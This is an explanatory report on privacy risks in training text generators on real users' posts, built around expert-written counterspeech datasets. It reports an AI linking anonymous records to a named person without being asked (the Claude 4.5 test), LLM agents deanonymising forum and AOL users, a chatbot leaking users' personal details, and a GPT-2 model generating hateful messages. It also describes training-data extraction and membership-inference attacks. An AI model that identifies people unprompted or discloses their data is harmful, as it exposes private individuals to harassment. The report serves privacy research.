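# Privacy and misuse risks of training text generators on real people's language, and the use of expert-written corpora instead

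## What does it mean for a text generator to model real people's language?

A text generator is a computer program that learns to write from existing text, much of it posts, comments and conversations that real people wrote for other purposes. A program trained on such material can repeat a private detail from someone's post, help a reader identify the author, reproduce the author's abusive language or imitate the author's style. Some researchers, especially those who build systems to respond to hate speech, therefore train their generators on exchanges that experts invented.

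Several non-governmental organisations (NGOs) train staff to reply to hateful posts, but the staff cannot keep up with the volume. In the writing sessions described in *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019), NGO workers took about eight minutes to write each reply. *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2022) compares five language models as aids for this work. The model proposes replies to a hateful post, and a staff member picks one and corrects it before using it. A model needs examples to propose sensible replies, and the researchers used about 4,000 hateful messages, each paired with a good answer. They could have copied such exchanges from a social network, paid strangers to write the answers, asked NGO staff to write them, or had another model draft them for people to correct. This choice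 determines whose language the finished system imitates.

### How a model learns to continue text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "so long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To turn this predictor into a writer, the program draws one word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. If it draws "all", the model in the example assigns 0.77 to "the" as the following word, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a longer continuation w₁ … wₙ of a context c, the same multiplication gives:

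P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next word of an existing passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next word slightly more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which a model completes at random early in training and sensibly later on. Repeating this procedure over a very large collection of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a base model that recurs in research on hate speech, on 8 million web pages.

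Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model on a smaller dataset for one task. Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, fine-tuned GPT-2 by running it three times through a set of hateful messages and replies, with special markers to show where each began and ended. After such training, a civil reply becomes probable once the marker that opens a reply appears. The model also keeps what it learned in its earlier training. One of the fine-tuned models generated a hateful message about "muggleborns", a persecuted group in the Harry Potter books that was not among the groups in the fine-tuning examples. The word almost certainly came from the web pages used to train the base model.

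A classifier, a program that only sorts text, can learn from the same posts, and it outputs a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Collecting and storing the posts is still a privacy problem, but in ordinary use a classifier cannot reproduce them. A generator outputs text, and training makes it more likely to produce the sentences in its dataset. It can therefore show a stranger a name, an insult or a striking phrase from one person's post.

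A model fine-tuned on hateful messages paired with replies can also learn to write the hateful messages. In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) prompted a fine-tuned GPT-2 with hateful messages to obtain replies. The model wrote the reply and then continued, producing new hateful messages with new replies to them. The researchers found this useful and collected 2,700 such exchanges for their next experiments.

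### Counterspeech and how researchers collect it

Counterspeech is a non-aggressive reply to hate speech that uses facts, arguments or empathy. An angry reply that insults the hateful writer does not count, even if it is well meant. Many papers call counterspeech a "counter-narrative". In *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, a survey of 43 studies, Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024) note that language technology researchers use the two terms interchangeably, while social scientists reserve "counter-narrative" for broader challenges to a dominant view, for instance in education or propaganda.

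Each training example pairs a hateful message with a reply, known as counterspeech. In a mild example from the dataset of Chung and colleagues, the message is "The veil is contrary to secularism" and the reply is "On the contrary, secularism allows every citizen to freely profess his faith." A few thousand such pairs make up a generation dataset, a collection of texts for training a model to write.

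Researchers obtain the pairs in four ways:

- **Crawling** collects real posts and replies automatically from online platforms. In 2018 Binny Mathew and colleagues searched Twitter for messages of the form "I hate" followed by the name of a group, then went through the answers by hand to find counterspeech.
- **Crowdsourcing** pays non-expert workers to write examples. Jing Qian and colleagues did this in 2019, but only for the replies: the hateful messages came from real users, so half of every pair was still somebody's post.
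- **Nichesourcing** has a small group of trained experts, such as NGO staff, write the examples. If they compose both halves, the result is an expert-written corpus.
- **Machine drafting with human editing** starts from a small set of pairs. A model fine-tuned on that set drafts new ones, and trained people accept, edit or reject each draft. The result is a machine-drafted corpus.

Cost explains much of the choice between crowd workers and NGO workers. Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2020) counted about 41,000 replies from more than 900 crowd workers, and about 4,000 pairs from about 100 NGO workers. Machine drafting is meant to match the quality of the NGO workers' writing while producing roughly as much text as the crowd workers.

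### Measuring how varied a collection is

A large collection of text can still be repetitive, and a model trained on it will be repetitive too. The usual measure is the repetition rate, which Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico (2014) examine in *The Repetition Rate of Text as a Predictor*, a study of machine translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it measures the share of distinct sequences that occur more than once. The rate is the geometric mean of these four shares (the fourth root of their product). Because longer texts repeat more, the calculation uses windows of 1,000 words.

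Two invented collections of three sentences each show the effect. The first reads: "You cannot blame all Muslims. You cannot blame all migrants. You cannot blame all women." Four of its seven distinct words recur. Counting only within sentences, so do three of its six distinct two-word sequences, two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The repetition rate is the fourth root of 4/7 × 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4, or about 0.41. The second collection reads: "Most migrants pay taxes. Who told you that migrants steal? My doctor fled a war." One word recurs, but no sequence of two or more words does, so the product includes zeros and the repetition rate is zero.

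Papers on counterspeech report the repetition rate multiplied by 100. After removing exact duplicates, Tekiroğlu and colleagues found rates of 4.83 for crowdsourced replies, 3.16 for crawled ones and 2.72 for nichesourced ones. So the experts' wording varied more than that of real Twitter users, which one might not expect of people writing to guidelines. But the rate measures only wording. "Any source?" and "Do you have a link?" make the same point, as the same researchers observe, but they count as entirely different in the repetition rate.

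### The argument for expert-written examples

In the ethics section of the 2022 paper, Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues explained that they chose their data to avoid "the risk of modeling the language of real individuals". They wanted to prevent privacy problems and keep out the abusive replies that non-experts might write. They added that the hate speech in each pair is kept as stereotypical as possible, meaning short, explicit, commonplace statements that express a familiar prejudice. A model trained on the dataset would have so little variety in its hateful language that they described this as "nearly precluding the misuse".

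The paper presents these points as one design decision, but they are separate claims and any of them could hold without the others.

The privacy claim is that a model cannot learn from real people's posts during fine-tuning if the dataset contains none. This is plausible, but it covers only the fine-tuning data. GPT-2, which did best overall in the 2022 comparison, had already learned from millions of web pages. The dataset, built by Fanton and colleagues, was also only partly the work of experts, despite being labelled "expert-based". Twenty NGO experts supplied 880 of its some 5,000 pairs, and GPT-2 drafted the rest for trained reviewers to check.

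The claim about quality concerns who writes the replies, and Tekiroğlu and colleagues provided direct evidence on this in 2020 by sorting 100 pairs from each kind of dataset. Half of the crawled replies were hostile, but none of the crowdsourced or expert-written (nichesourced) ones were. This supports the case against crawling, but it does not show that only experts can keep abuse out, because crowdworkers did too. The crowdworkers argued less well than the experts, with 76 of their 100 replies merely denouncing the message, compared with 10 of the experts'.

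The misuse claim depends on what the hateful half contains and how much a model can do with it, not on whether the author is real or an expert. An NGO worker could invent fresh and persuasive hate speech, and a crawler could keep only the most clichéd posts it found. The researchers do not seem to have trusted this safeguard on its own, since they also restricted which models they released and to whom.

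The argument developed over several years, and parts of it began for reasons other than safety. When Chung and colleagues had NGO staff write the *CONAN* pairs in 2019, they wanted to protect the privacy of the staff, whom hateful users might track down and attack if a dataset exposed their real online activity. They also objected that crawled replies were often offensive. The hate speech in the dataset was already "prototypical", because they wanted to cover the typical arguments against Islam evenly and be free to share the hateful texts along with the replies. For copyright reasons, a crawled dataset usually contains only the identification numbers of posts, and the Twitter collection had soon lost more than 60% of its pairs as posts disappeared.

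By 2022 researchers were describing the same features as protections for the public. Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*, made the strongest claim, that data created from scratch poses no threat to personal privacy. They kept the hate speech "simple and stereotypical" to limit misuse, and ended every dialogue with counterspeech. Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026), in *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, take a similar but more cautious position on a dataset of invented conversations in five languages. They write that creating fictitious dialogues "reduces privacy risks" and that ending each one with counterspeech reduces the risk of misuse.

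This repetition should not count as independent confirmation, because Marco Guerini of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler is an author of all these counterspeech papers, from *CONAN* to *CATCH-ME*. Their ethics statements include no measurements of the claimed benefits for privacy and against misuse.

### Modelling a population and modelling a person

Modeling "the language of real individuals" can mean modeling how a population writes or how one particular person writes. A model fine-tuned on replies from a hundred people learns what those people tend to do, such as answer an accusation with a question. A model of one named person would be built to produce what that person would say, perhaps by training it only on their posts.

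When experts write the corpus, the first kind of model still models real people, but they come from a different population, whose members know what they are writing for. In the English part of *CONAN*, people with a university degree wrote 95% of the replies. Expert writing also carries traces of narrower groups, such as the writer's gender. Chung and colleagues showed judges 230 pairs by four men and four women of similar age, who had all followed the same guidelines. The judges said they would definitely use the reply themselves 47% of the time when the writer was of their own gender and 32% of the time otherwise.

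Some systems also write to a profile, which falls between modeling a population and modeling one person. Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues describe counterspeech generators that receive a description of a character and adapt their replies to it. The character can be fictional, but if the description is replaced with enough of a living person's posts, the same approach imitates that person.

The two kinds of model can overlap, whatever the developer intends. OpenAI states that it trains its models for general abilities and "not to build profiles of individuals". It also states that its training data includes public forum and blog posts, and that answers may contain personal information about people who appear repeatedly on the public internet. Both statements can be true, because next-word prediction works the same way on every kind of sentence. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences from which a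 model can learn that roses are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. The last is a fact about one person, and a model can learn it without being able to write in her style.

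## How can a trained model reveal what real users wrote?

Memorisation is when a model stores passages from its training data so that it can reproduce them. It results from the same next-word training that teaches the model grammar and general facts. A base model learns from many web pages that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, but it can also learn a phone number that appears in only one forum post.

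### Why training stores rare strings

Suppose a dataset contains a post in which a woman asks readers to call her brother Tomas about a flat and gives his eight-digit number. A base model can predict many of the ordinary words from its general knowledge of English, but not the digits. If it treats all ten digits as equally likely at each position, it assigns the full number a probability of 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million.

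During training, the model incurs a penalty of −ln p for each word, where p is the probability it had assigned to the word that came next. The penalty is 0.05 for a predictable word with p = 0.95 and 2.3 for a digit with p = 0.1. The model computes a score for every candidate word and then converts the scores into probabilities. A training step pushes up the right word's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.05 for the predictable word and 0.9 for the digit, so the push on the digit is eighteen times as strong.

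For most words, the model can lower the penalty by learning a pattern that also helps with other posts, for instance that a name often follows "call my brother". No pattern predicts Tomas's number, so the model can lower the penalty on those digits only by storing them. The formula calculates the penalty the same way for a private phone number as for a public fact, such as the date of a famous battle.

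Training on a passage once usually has little lasting effect on the model, because thousands of other passages push the same parameters in other directions. But small increases in the probability of each digit multiply into a large increase for the whole number. If training raises the probability of each digit in an eight-digit number from 0.1 to 0.42, the model will write the full number about once in a thousand attempts, since 0.42⁸ is roughly 0.001. At 0.9 per digit, it will write the number 43% of the time.

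A model memorises text more strongly when that text is repeated in its training data. If the same post appears five times in a dataset and the model goes through the dataset three times, training adjusts the model 15 times towards producing the same digits. Online text contains many such copies because people quote and repost each other and end their messages with the same contact details. Larger models also tend to memorise more, since they have more parameters in which to store exceptions to the general patterns.

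Fine-tuning datasets are small, and developers usually train on them several times. Fanton and colleagues made three passes through their dataset of hateful messages and replies. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues made 10 to 25 passes, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning can also bring back passages that the base model had memorised, as *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains.

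### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a training passage out of a model by prompting it. To measure it, researchers usually split a training passage in two, give the model the first part and check whether its output matches the second part word for word. Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. This makes the output the same every time, so researchers need only one attempt to determine whether a passage counts as extracted.

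People who use a chatbot get random draws instead, and they can ask as often as they like. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed a measure that depends on the number of attempts. If one sample reproduces a passage with probability p, then n samples all fail to do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

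1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If training has raised the probability of Tomas's number to p = 0.001, a single sample will almost certainly not contain it. With n = 1,000 samples, the probability that at least one contains it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 3,000 samples it is about 95%. A model that was not trained on the number and generated digits at random would have only a 0.001% chance of producing it in 1,000 samples.

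Someone who draws the thousand samples must still recognise the right one. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is easy for phone numbers and credit card numbers, because people can check them outside the model. A remark from a private conversation is harder to confirm, which gives its author a little protection.

Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that the model has memorized. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, a model with 12 billion parameters continued a training passage correctly for 36 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model ranked the correct next token second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the passage. Random sampling reproduced the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts.

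Membership inference means determining whether a text that the tester already has was in the training data. A simple test compares the model's penalty on that text with its penalty on similar texts that were not used in training. An unusually low penalty suggests that the text was in the training data. A successful test reveals no new wording, but it can still do harm. If a dataset contains only messages from a clinic's patients, anyone who can show that a message was in it learns that its author was a patient.

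Researchers usually score these tests by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has 1.

### What researchers have measured

In the first large extraction study, from 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages word for word using only prompts and the model's output. Some of these passages were rare and sensitive, according to the summary in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Szep and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a model can memorise a passage that appears only once in its training data. The study showed that extraction was possible, but a count of successes does not measure how likely any one person's text is to be extracted.

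Hayes and colleagues measured how much real correspondence they could extract from Pythia, a family of open models whose training data includes the Enron emails, written by employees of a collapsed American energy company. They tested 10,000 examples from the emails. With one greedy attempt per example, they extracted 0.76% of the examples from the model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3% from the one with 2.8 billion and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. With repeated sampling, they extracted up to 9.04% from the 2.8-billion model and up to 16.07% from the 12-billion model.

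Some of these matches could be lucky guesses, so the researchers ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails that they treated as unseen. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of the Enron examples had at least a 90% chance of appearing in the output of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails, so luck explains very little of the result.

Pythia is unusual because its training data is public. Outsiders cannot check the training data of most leading models, as *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) notes, and this makes memorisation hard to establish. Fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the data themselves. They also more closely resemble training a model on a few thousand forum posts.

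Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) report the most detailed recent experiment of this kind in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four open models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among these examples, each with the text that led up to it. Each address or number appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. After training each model on the data three times, they gave it the leading text and checked whether its output contained the address or number.

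Extraction rose steeply with the number of copies, but at very different points for different models. Llama 3.2 1B produced 16.4% of the details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size, produced almost none of the details that appeared ten times or fewer, 7.7% of those with twenty copies and 61.7% of those with fifty.

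Since each group contained different addresses and numbers, some groups might have been easier to memorise. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, training Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 details at each level of repetition. On average, they extracted 0% of the details at one copy, 36% at five, 90% at ten, 95% at twenty and 98% at fifty. This is strong evidence that repetition itself causes the increase.

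Noor and colleagues also ran a membership test on each model. The table shows the test's AUC beside the lowest number of copies tested at which they could extract at least half of the details.

| Model | Copies at which extraction reached half | Membership test (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 0.51 |
| VaultGemma 1B | not reached (45.8% at 50 copies) | 0.70 |

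VaultGemma's developers trained the base model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the result. That guarantee covers only data from the first training stage, not details added later by fine-tuning. The researchers still recovered nearly half of the details they had planted fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

The experiment's training data probably led it to overstate the danger. The planted examples asked the model to fill in a missing private detail, and another part of the data taught it to pick personal details out of texts, so it was repeatedly trained to write them. The experiment may also understate the danger in another respect, because the researchers used small models and updated only a small set of added parameters. They caution that larger models, or models whose parameters are all updated, may behave differently.

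Szep and colleagues studied models that had no reason to write personal details. One of their datasets contained 26,306 discharge summaries from a German university hospital, from which the models learned to write follow-up plans. The input reports included people's names, which were irrelevant to the plans. After training, the researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name in a report and looked for names in its output.

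After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 3B produced 1,236 different names that appeared somewhere in the hospital's records, up from 558 before. The records were private, so the base model had presumably never seen them and must have produced most of the 558 matches by guessing common German names. When the researchers counted only the correct name in the correct place, the 3B model scored six hits both before and after fine-tuning. The larger Llama 3.1 8B produced fewer different names after fine-tuning than before. So the models had absorbed names from the records, but they seldom put the right name back into the right patient's report.

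Szep and colleagues also found that how often a name occurred in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often a model produced it, and they conclude that frequency is a poor predictor of memorisation. This seems to contradict the steep curves in Noor and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because the models were learning to write different things. Noor and colleagues made the email address the answer that the model had to give, so every copy trained it to produce that address. In the hospital data, names were only part of the surrounding text. Some of the most frequent names were in document headers, and the model memorised those only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) about tenfold.

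Training a counterspeech generator resembles the first experiment more closely, because the model learns to write the replies and, in some cases, the hateful messages too. When real users wrote those messages, the model is trained to produce their words.

### How far the low averages reassure

Those who consider the risk small can point out that models never reproduce most of their training text and that many membership tests do little better than chance. The measurements support much of this. Even with repeated sampling, Hayes and colleagues could not extract about 84% of the Enron examples from the largest model they tested. When Noor and colleagues ran the repetition experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they extracted none of the details that appeared once. A small model is fairly unlikely to reproduce, word for word, an ordinary post that appears once in its training data.

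The membership results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Gemma 3 1B had an AUC of 0.51, which is near chance, yet the researchers extracted about 49 of the 80 details that appeared fifty times. The AUC covers all 800 planted details, most of which appeared ten times or fewer. An overall score like this can stay near chance while the model exposes a few people completely. The scores also depend on how the developer trains the model. With other training settings, the same test reached AUCs above 0.96 on several models.

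A developer also cannot use the test to find the people at risk and remove their text. Noor and colleagues checked whether it could pick out the planted details that they would later extract, and it scored 0.54. A simpler measure based on the model's penalty scored 0.69, which is better than chance, but it would still miss many of the people at risk.

The risk to someone whose text is rare depends on how it is rare. A passage that occurs only once in the dataset has a low extraction rate. A passage with unusual content is less protected because no general pattern predicts it, so if a model does produce it, it almost certainly came from memory, and a reader may recognise the person it describes. Unusual content can also be repeated. For example, a man may be the only person in a dataset with a particular phone number but have put it at the end of forty posts. The experiments found the highest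 extraction rates for details like this, which belong to one person but appear often in the training data.

Most of these figures also count only exact matches. A model that retells someone's account of an assault in slightly different words has exposed that person too, but the standard test does not count it. Hayes and colleagues define a version of their measure that includes near matches, but note that it can require a lot of computation. Exact-match rates are therefore best read as a lower limit on what a model can reveal.

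### The Lee Luda case

A chatbot can also reveal what users wrote without memorising anything, if its developers store real messages and let it send them. This happened in South Korea in the winter of 2020–21 with Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old female student. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released it on Facebook Messenger, where it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month.

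The company also ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, where people submitted their private conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. For a fee, Science of Love estimated from a conversation how much affection the other person felt. The Korea Times (2021) reported that Science of Love users did not know Scatter Lab was using the messages to develop AI. According to Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, the consent of the other person in each conversation, who had not necessarily used the app, also became an issue.

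The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarizes the findings of the country's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Scatter Lab trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database of responses. When someone wrote to Lee Luda, the program replied with one of these messages.

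The low extraction rates from the experiments do not apply to messages in that database, because the system was designed to send them unchanged rather than generate them word by word from its parameters. The case is therefore poor evidence about memorisation, but it is good evidence of what can happen when a company builds a conversational system directly from private messages.

What the chatbot disclosed is less certain than what the company collected. The Korea Times reported that the chatbot gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. Users told reporters that it had mentioned real names and detailed addresses, and some claimed that it imitated a former partner's way of talking when given the partner's pet name, according to Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*.

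Scatter Lab denied that the data could identify anyone. In a statement quoted in Asia Economy's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, it said it had removed names, nicknames, email addresses and all numbers. If it had deleted every number, the chatbot could hardly have given out account numbers. The regulator's finding about the training data contradicts the company, but the published summaries of the decision do not mention bank details or describe what the chatbot told its users. The claims about its replies therefore rest on what users and the press reported.

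The regulator documented one leak in detail, which came from files Scatter Lab had posted online rather than from its chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company had its AI models on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages that any visitor could read. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations, as well as people's gender and relationships. The company admitted that the files included samples from its internal tests. Cho reported that it had used an automatic filter to remove real names, but the filter had missed some.

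On 28 April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It was the commission's first penalty against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the total comprised a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine. Some of the violations did not involve the chatbot's replies. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.

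The company's main defence was that users had agreed to a privacy policy that mentioned "new service development". The commission rejected this, because nobody who read those words could have expected their private messages to go into a chatbot. The fine came to about 172 won, or roughly 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users.

Users also sued Scatter Lab. About 300 people initially joined the collective lawsuit, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the plaintiffs' favour, finding that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent, according to *South Korea* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, meaning that it had replaced or removed identifying details, and that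 training the model was scientific research, for which the law requires no consent.

The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, so even the smallest payment was almost 600 times the fine per user. Scatter Lab appealed within weeks (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). In August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that creates a legal basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest, as the regulator announced in *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026).

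## Can the people quoted in a dataset be found, and did they agree to be in it?

A published dataset can expose people even if nobody trains a model on it, as Scatter Lab's files on GitHub showed. Researchers have measured low extraction rates on trained models, but those rates don't apply here, because anyone who downloads a dataset gets every sentence in it word for word.

### From a quotation to an account

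Removing usernames from a collection of posts does not hide the authors for long. Search engines index most public posts, so a reader can search for a distinctive sentence and find the original post and the account behind it. This is known as reverse search. The reader can then see what else the person has written, often over many years.

*Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) examined 112 public health articles that used Twitter data, 81 of which quoted at least one tweet. By searching for the quoted words, the researchers found at least one account holder in 68 of those 81 articles (84%). The success rate for a single tweet may have been lower, because an article with several quotations gave them several chances.

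Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, later tested whether individual quotations from Reddit, a network of discussion forums, could be traced. Reagle located the sources of 38 of the 41 word-for-word quotations in three research reports. Rewording gave only partial protection. Reagle still found sources in 11 of 19 reports whose authors said they had changed the wording. Some had changed very little, for instance by adding one adjective to a phrase of twenty words.

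Reagle searched only for phrases of more than ten words, because shorter ones match too many posts. A reply such as "Any source?" is therefore fairly hard to trace. But many counterspeech replies are long enough to search for. Even the short reply about secularism quoted earlier from *CONAN* has twelve words in English.

Researchers who quote posts often do little to prevent the people quoted from being found. According to *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, a review of studies on health care, 52 of the 76 studies that quoted users used only verbatim quotes, and 17 of those 52 described steps to hide the users' identities. A research article usually quotes a handful of posts, but a dataset crawled to train a text generator contains thousands and must include their full text because the model learns to produce text like it.

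### Why counterspeech workers are at particular risk

In 2019, Chung and colleagues avoided using real replies because they feared that hateful users would track down NGO staff. Three years later, *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* explained that malicious users could search for the text in a dataset and identify the accounts that had posted it. The paper describes this as a form of doxing, exposing someone's identity so that others can harass them. NGO staff usually work undercover, so exposure would also make their accounts useless for further work.

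A dataset of real replies by NGO staff would reveal that every account in it belongs to an NGO. These replies are already public, and a hateful user who receives one can see which account sent it, but does not know who runs it. Hostile readers of the dataset could follow those accounts into other conversations.

They would also need to find only one reply per person. Suppose a staff member has contributed 40 replies, and a search for each one has a 10% chance of finding it. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. Reagle's success rate for verbatim quotations was far above 10%.

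There is strong evidence that an attacker could use this route, but no strong evidence that anyone has. Neither of these counterspeech papers reports an attack that began with a dataset, and Reagle knew of no case in which a research report had led to harm for the users it quoted. But victims may not know how an attacker found them, so the absence of known cases is only weakly reassuring.

The danger extends beyond paid staff, which is why Bonaldi and colleagues warn in their survey against scraping replies from a list of activists' accounts. Volunteers who answer hate speech on their own may be easier to harm, since they have no organisation to support them and may post under their real names.

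### Identifying people from what they write about

Even if a dataset builder reworded every post so thoroughly that no search engine could find it, the content could still identify the author, because details that are common separately can be rare in combination. If one in 100 adults in a city of 400,000 adults is a nurse, one in 200 grew up in Portugal and one in 20 keeps bees, and these traits are unrelated, there are 4,000 nurses, 20 nurses who grew up in Portugal and one who also keeps bees. A few posts that mention all three facts would identify that person. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

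Writing style provides further clues, such as how often someone uses words like "of" and "although" or how they build sentences. Researchers have long studied these signals, but standard tests of whether two texts share an author have involved only about 100 writers.

For years, most people were hard to identify from their posts because an investigator had to read them, guess at the author's circumstances and look for someone who fitted. Language models have made each of these steps easier. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer an author's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts with high accuracy, using the same clues as a skilled investigator at much lower cost. In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues reported 85–92% accuracy for a system of four cooperating models that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts. The researchers still searched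 LinkedIn by hand to connect those attributes to real people.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated that last step too. They studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, usernames and links from a description of each user and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and it declined to name almost all of the others. 90% of the names it gave were therefore correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

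Three larger experiments used fixed pools of accounts so that the researchers could compare their system with an older method. That method is adapted from the one Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to re-identify Netflix customers from their film ratings. The table shows how many people each method identified when the researchers required 99% of its guesses to be right.

| Task | Candidates | Language models | Older method |
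|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later posts, at least a year apart | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

Increasing the number of candidates protected people surprisingly little. When the researchers required only 90% of guesses to be right, the system matched 68.3% of LinkedIn profiles among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. They estimate that it would match about 45% among a million, although this extrapolates well beyond the data.

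The amount of text mattered more. In the film experiment, the system identified 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful user. People who link their forum account to their professional profile are not trying to hide, and they may reveal more in their posts than others do. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. They ran a much smaller test on people whose names had been withheld, using interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

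Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested agents on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names and selected 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had chosen promising cases, so this one-in-four rate can't be generalized to all AOL users. Still, the result shows that methods nobody had in 2006 can identify people in a dataset released then.

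The same researchers repeated the Netflix test with 1,000 customers. When the agents knew only two of a customer's film ratings, with some errors added, GPT-5 identified the right customer 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older method. Claude 4.5 did so only 53.3% of the time, so the advantage depended on the model. In another test, which used constructed cases, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to a named person in 16 of 20 cases, even though its instructions described an ordinary analysis and did not ask for an identity. Someone studying a dataset might therefore identify the people quoted in it by accident.

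Lermen and colleagues gave their system many posts by each person, whereas a hate speech/counterspeech pair may contain only one short message from each of its two authors. A reworded pair with no personal details would probably give an agent too little information to identify them. Publishing the pair verbatim makes identification easier, because a reverse search for one sentence can lead to an account with hundreds of posts, all of which the agent can then use.

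### Whether users know and accept it

Most people whose posts end up in a research collection never hear about it. Reagle quotes a study by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes, who found that few Twitter users knew researchers could use their public tweets. A majority thought researchers should not use them without consent. Users' answers varied with who was doing the research, how, and on what subject.

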